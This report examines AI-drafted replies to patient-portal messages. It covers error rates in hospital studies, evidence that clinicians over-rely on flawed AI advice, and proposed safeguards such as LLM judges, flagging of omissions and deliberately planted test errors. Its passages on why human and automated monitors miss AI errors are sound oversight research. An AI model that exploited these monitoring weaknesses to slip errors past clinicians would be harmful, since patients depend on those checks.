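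The most recent comparison, by Cao and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, used cancer patients' messages from early 2026. Six clinicians thought about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% of those from two hospital-run systems that could search the patient's records. Epic's drafts also became less complete as the messages got harder, while the other systems' drafts barely changed. Some reviewers complained that Epic's drafts acknowledged and reassured patients without answering their questions.

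Better access to records did not remove the errors. For one prostate cancer patient, all three systems recommended a blood test every six months, which was wrong for him. One Gemini draft mentioned a medication not in the patient's chart, and another told a patient to fast before a test that does not require it. Cao and colleagues did not count errors systematically, so their results don't show which system is safer. The hospital-run drafts leave out less, but a clinician still has to check the chart to catch an invented medication.

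## Whether clinicians catch the errors, and what helps them

The two sides are arguing over a number: how many harmful replies reach patients because a clinician started from a bad draft. It is the product of four terms:

harmful replies sent = drafts made × share harmful × share of those used × share of those left uncorrected

Hospitals can count the first term from their own records. For the second, the Boston oncologists judged in 7.7% of ratings that an unedited draft could cause severe harm or death, but the messages were simulated and many described emergencies. Studies of live deployments often report that clinicians use between 10% and 20% of all drafts. The third term is the rate for harmful drafts alone, which should be lower if clinicians recognize them. No deployment study described so far measured the fourth term.

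Every value in the following example is assumed. A hospital system makes 100,000 drafts a year, and 1% of them are harmful.

| Assumed values | If review works well | If review works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful drafts that clinicians use | 5%, or 50 | 20%, or 200 |
| Of those, left uncorrected | 10%, or 5 | 60%, or 120 |

The drafts are equally bad in both columns, but one hospital sends 5 harmful replies and the other sends 120. Better drafts would lower both numbers, but a hospital still wouldn't know which column it is in.

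The formula doesn't account for clinicians who discard a bad draft and write a reply from scratch, but may still be anchored by what they read. It also leaves out the harmful replies that clinicians write without any help, so drafting could reduce harm overall even if the product is well above zero.

### Which drafts clinicians keep

Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) at Stanford provide the best evidence on the third term. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, they compared the drafts that clinicians used with the ones they discarded. They sampled 1,570 messages from late 2024 and early 2025 and used a language model to check each draft for errors. They gave the model the patient's message, the draft, some data from the record and up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies. The model first classified the draft as containing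 an error or not, and then selected from a list of 59 error types.

The judge found 36 errors in the 132 drafts that clinicians had used (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the 1,438 they had discarded (0.69 per draft). These are averages, and only about a fifth of all the drafts had any errors. Still, the gap is large and supports the claim that clinicians tend to pass over the worse drafts.

The types of error matter more for safety. Used drafts were less likely to leave part of the patient's question unanswered, contain another patient's data or greet the patient by the wrong name, all of which are easy to spot. A few clinical errors were relatively more common in used drafts, including failure to direct the patient to more urgent care (up 1.1 percentage points) and missing advice on what to do if things got worse (up 0.4 points). The researchers had expected this pattern, in which clinicians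 avoid drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtle errors.

The 1.1-point rise would be the most direct support yet for the critics, but it amounts to fewer than two of the 132 drafts, whether the points are shares of drafts or shares of errors, which the paper does not make clear. The researchers also give no significance test. The safer conclusion is that the clinicians' review worked on obvious errors, with no sign that it worked on missed urgency.

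The automated judge is also unreliable. The team compared its labels with a physician's on 100 of the drafts. The judge assigned 134 error labels, and the physician agreed with 59 of them, for a precision of 0.44. The physician assigned 102, so the judge's recall was 0.58. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge was least sensitive to problems of clinical reasoning, the errors most likely to hurt someone, reporting them in 36 drafts compared with the physician's 54. It reported problems of communication in 32 drafts, compared with the physician's 16.

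The researchers judged the drafts, not the replies that patients received, so the study provides evidence about the third term of the formula but not the fourth. A clinician who used a draft with a missed escalation may have added the urgent advice before sending it.

### What doctors change when they edit

In the cataract study by Sharma and colleagues, eye doctors caught some plain errors while editing the drafts. One draft said that no needle goes into the eye during surgery, and a doctor corrected it to say that some steps do use needles. Another said to fast for six hours, the rule for general anesthesia, when cataract surgery normally needs only two.

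When the clinicians edited drafts directly, they made 39 deletions and only 14 additions. This is partly good sense, since wordy drafts need cutting, but one doctor also described how awkward it was to add anything. A new sentence had to match the grammar of the AI text, and "it is hard to figure out where to fit this new sentence". This small obstacle makes it harder to fix a draft with missing content.

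The doctors also said they paid attention differently when writing and when editing. One who was writing from scratch kept wondering, "Am I forgetting something?" Editing a draft meant scanning a long text for things to change, which mostly doesn't involve looking for omissions. These remarks come from a few people in group discussions, but they fit how research on automation explains omission errors.

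The edited answers were still safer on average than those written from scratch, but the routine questions contained no worrying symptom for a doctor to overlook.

### Experiments with planted errors

Studies of medical diagnosis have measured the effect of wrong advice more directly, because researchers can plant the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

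Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. Only half of the cases in the flawed-advice group had errors in the advice, so performance on those cases probably dropped more than the averages suggest.

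The course did not fully protect these physicians from flawed AI advice. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot separate the effect of receiving three wrong recommendations from the effect of losing three correct ones.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found much larger effects. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

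| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging notes that this study also lacked a comparison with unaided reading. Some of the 12 images may have been hard for anyone.

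In a smaller experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The AI's errors on those images were omissions, not false prompts. This is the nearest parallel in the diagnostic research to a draft that answers a patient's question about Thursday's appointment but leaves out the fever the patient also mentioned.

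It is uncertain how much of this carries over to the inbox. Errors should be easier to catch there in two respects. A patient with a fever may state it in plain words, whereas a radiologist has to find a faint shape in an image, and the clinician may know the patient well. But shorter reading times could make errors harder to catch. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, while the San Diego physicians with drafts typically spent about half a minute reading. The researchers also made errors far more common than they would be in a usable product, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiments are good evidence that trained clinicians follow wrong advice and overlook what a tool leaves out, but their percentages are not estimates of the fourth term in the formula.

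Wrong advice from people seems to mislead physicians too. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. Labeling a draft as AI-written may therefore do little on its own.

### The limits of vigilance

In a JAMA commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) concluded from this kind of evidence that hospitals should not rely on vigilance alone to keep AI safe, because people are prone to error and cannot be counted on to stay watchful. They called for designs that make human oversight work better.

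AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, describes the psychology behind why clinicians may miss AI errors and names patient-message drafts as one case. People monitor an automated system less well when it is highly reliable, so a clinician who rarely sees an error becomes less likely to catch the next one. People also rely on automation more when they are busy. Hospitals adopt these tools to reduce clinicians' workload, and the easiest way for a clinician to reduce it is to review less carefully.

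If this is right, some of the benefit of improving the drafts may be lost. Going from 10 harmful drafts in 1,000 to 2 cuts the second term of the formula by 80%, but clinicians may respond by using a larger share of the harmful drafts and correcting fewer. In Stanford Medicine's podcast interview *Robert Wachter on the Digital Doctor, the Trust Gap* (2026), Wachter describes tools that are right often enough to be useful but wrong often enough to need watching, and says people "were not built for" that task.

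Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in the BMJ paper *Clinician in the loop* that the rule unfairly moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and attention.

Supporters have two good answers. The first is that reviewing drafts differs from monitoring a screen on which nothing happens, because clinicians have to answer the patient anyway. In most deployments they also reject the great majority of drafts, which doesn't suggest inattention. This answer is convincing for the drafts of 2023 and 2024, but it weakens as drafts improve and clinicians accept more of them.

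The second answer is stronger because unaided clinicians are not reliably vigilant either, so the right comparison is between a tired clinician with a draft and a tired clinician without one. Mammography shows that AI can improve results overall despite automation bias. In a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with standard reading by two radiologists, and false alarms did not increase. The readers in that trial were presumably as susceptible to bad suggestions as those in the experiments, but the good suggestions helped more than the bad ones hurt.

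It is unknown whether drafts would pass a similar test, and Sánchez offers a reason for doubt. A radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, but Sánchez hypothesizes that checking a fluent conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. That may explain why, in a trial with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 raised diagnostic scores only from 74% to 76%, a difference that could be chance, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The hypothesis fits drafts rather well, since confirming that a reply leaves nothing out means working out what it should contain.

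Human review reduces errors in some settings. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, cites evidence that clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. But clinicians who dictate a note already know what it should say, while those opening a draft reply may not yet have decided what to tell the patient. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

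### Automated checks

Wachter guesses that in the long run a second AI will do more to catch the first one's errors than a person will. The Stanford judge was built to flag errors before a draft reaches the clinician. Giving it local examples of similar past messages and replies raised its F1 score from 0.26 to 0.50. Even then, more than half of its error labels were false alarms by the physician's standard, and it missed about four in ten of the errors the physician found. Clinicians who see that many false alarms may learn to ignore them.

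Newer models are probably better at catching errors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), GPT-5 flagged nearly all of the true errors in a test on clinical texts. That result covers only texts that contained an error, so it gives no rate of false alarms. The models had the most difficulty with errors in how to manage a patient's care, while the two doctors in the comparison did well on them. Advice to wait when a patient should come in is an error of that kind.

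*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test of whether language models acting as judges could detect eight types of planted error in the work of AI agents that use patient records. The judges needed data from the record to detect errors that were not apparent from the agent's final answer. Seeing the agent's reasoning helped little, and judges specialized in medicine were not necessarily better. This suggests that a second model checking a draft reply to a patient would miss some of the same errors as the first if it read only the patient's message and the draft.

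The most relevant test for omissions is *CARE* (2026), a system that flags important content left out of AI summaries of medical texts. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, reviewed summaries with and without the flags. Without the flags, they identified 50.4% of the true omissions, even though they knew they were looking for omissions. With the flags, coverage rose to 79.0%, but that figure includes every omission the system flagged, whether or not the clinician did anything about it. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 points, which could be due to chance.

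### Changing how clinicians work with drafts

Another approach is to keep the same draft but change how the clinician edits it. Sharma and colleagues compared direct editing with editing by instruction, in which the doctor tells the AI what to change. Raters judged the answers edited by instruction less harmful, a small but statistically significant difference. Doctors also edited more answers this way, 51 of 144 compared with 34. Instructions may make it easier to add missing advice because the doctor does not have to fit a new sentence into the text.

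Answers that doctors revised by instructing the software took 85 seconds on average, compared with 50 for those they edited directly and 52 for those they wrote from scratch. In five cases the software made a different change from the one the doctor had asked for, such as deleting the second sentence instead of the third. The interface highlighted every change, which helped the doctors notice these mistakes. Without highlighting, revising by instruction could introduce new errors after the doctor had finished checking.

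In an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested that AI systems should show how probable each output is and that users should feel accountable for their decisions. Clinicians already answer for the replies they send, so the second suggestion adds little here. The evidence on showing probabilities is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, describes a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI signaled high certainty. Hospitals should worry most about a confident draft that misses an emergency, and a certainty score could make such a draft more persuasive.

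The same review found that clinicians agreed with an AI more often when it recommended an action than when it presented information neutrally. A draft reply is written as advice to the patient. A short list of the patient's symptoms and relevant record data might steer the clinician less, but it would also save less typing. Teaching clinicians about AI seems less promising than changing the format, since the studies in the review found that knowledge of AI had either no effect on decisions or a harmful one.

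When asked for ideas about keeping people alert, Wachter admitted to having "almost none" but mentioned two. One is to withhold the AI's answer until the clinician has committed to a view. In an inbox, the software could hide the draft until the clinician had chosen how soon the patient needs care. A clinician who had just marked the feverish chemotherapy patient as an emergency would then be more likely to notice that the draft only confirms Thursday's appointment. This would directly counter anchoring and add a click or two per message.

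There is little evidence that answering before seeing the AI's answer helps people catch its errors, and one result is discouraging. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested 48 participants with a diagnostic AI that became less reliable during the experiment. Half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Afterwards, only three people in each group of 24 reported the decline without prompting. When asked directly about changes in the system, 8 of those who had answered first said they had noticed it getting worse, compared with 10 of the others. Answering first did not help participants notice that the system was failing, though it might still help people resist a single bad answer.

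Wachter's other idea comes from airport security, where screeners occasionally see a fake image of a weapon, inserted to test their attention. A hospital could occasionally put a wrong medication in a draft or leave out a warning. This would give clinicians a reason to expect errors, and the hospital would learn how many of the planted ones they catch. The software would have to block any reply in which the planted error remained, and tell the clinician promptly so that the patient didn't wait long for an answer.
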